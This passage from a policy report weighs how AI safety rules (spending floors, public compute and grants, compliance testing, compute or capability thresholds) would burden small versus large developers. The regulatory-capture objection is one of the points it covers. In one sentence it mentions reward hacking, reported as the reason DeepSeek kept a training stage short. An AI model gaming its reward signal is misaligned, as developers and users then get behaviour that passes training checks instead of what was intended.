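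A floor also rewards using compute rather than getting results. DeepSeek kept the preference-based stage of R1's training short to avoid reward hacking, so requiring more GPU-hours would not have helped. A small team that makes its model refuse harmful requests with a $12 dataset would have to find other uses for compute to meet its quota. Floors make more sense for research at the largest companies, where extra compute can go to open problems, than for the alignment training of every released model.

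### Shared compute and public grants

Shared compute can reduce the fixed costs that burden small developers most. It already does so on a modest scale, since the CantoneseLLM v2 and Olmo 3 teams both relied partly on borrowed or public machines. For a small team, access to many connected chips at once can matter more than the money.

Grants for published research could reduce the cost of alignment for everyone. A public programme could pay for a study like ScaleRL that examines honesty or careful behaviour in agents, though it would probably cost more than ScaleRL's $800,000. Public money would add most here, because a company has little reason to fund work whose results its competitors can use. In the race model, developers benefit without spending more, because each gets more safety from what it already spends.

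Neither kind of support makes a developer use what researchers find. A company that avoids refusals because its customers dislike them will still avoid them even if refusals cost nothing to add. Grants also cannot remove the compute a method needs for each query, except by paying for research that moves that compute into training.

### Whether the rules favour large companies

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", according to Axios in December 2026, meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit. Anthropic would have to follow the rules, but it could pay for compliance more easily than a new competitor.

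The economic part of the objection is sound wherever compliance has a fixed cost. If the required tests cost $2 million per model, they would equal 12% of the full $16.7 million price of Olmo 3's compute, but only 0.04% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Evaluators working inside a company would also need secure access and staff to answer their questions, and those costs do not shrink with the company's size.

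The objection applies less to the other proposals. A spending floor takes the same share from everyone. Speed limits most constrain the companies closest to the frontier, including Anthropic, and don't affect a university group that fine-tunes last year's model. Amodei addresses the proposals to frontier AI, so their effect on small developers depends on how Congress defines that term. A threshold based on training compute would exempt most small teams, but it could miss a company that uses little compute to gain dangerous capabilities by distilling from a stronger model. A threshold based on capabilities would cover that company, but applying it requires someone to test the model first.

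In a related complaint, Mistral told Axios that the *AI Safety Index* ratings penalize open developers, and that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Rules that only closed models can meet, such as a duty to monitor every user, would concentrate those decisions further. Tests of a model's behaviour would not necessarily have this effect, because evaluators can run them on downloaded weights.

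Public testing would remove much of the fixed cost. CAISI could offer small developers the tests it ran on GLM-5.2, but before release and for a fee that rises with revenue. Large companies would then pay for most of the system, and small developers would pay mainly to fix the faults the tests found. Congress may be more willing to pass such legislation from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could still resist any bill.
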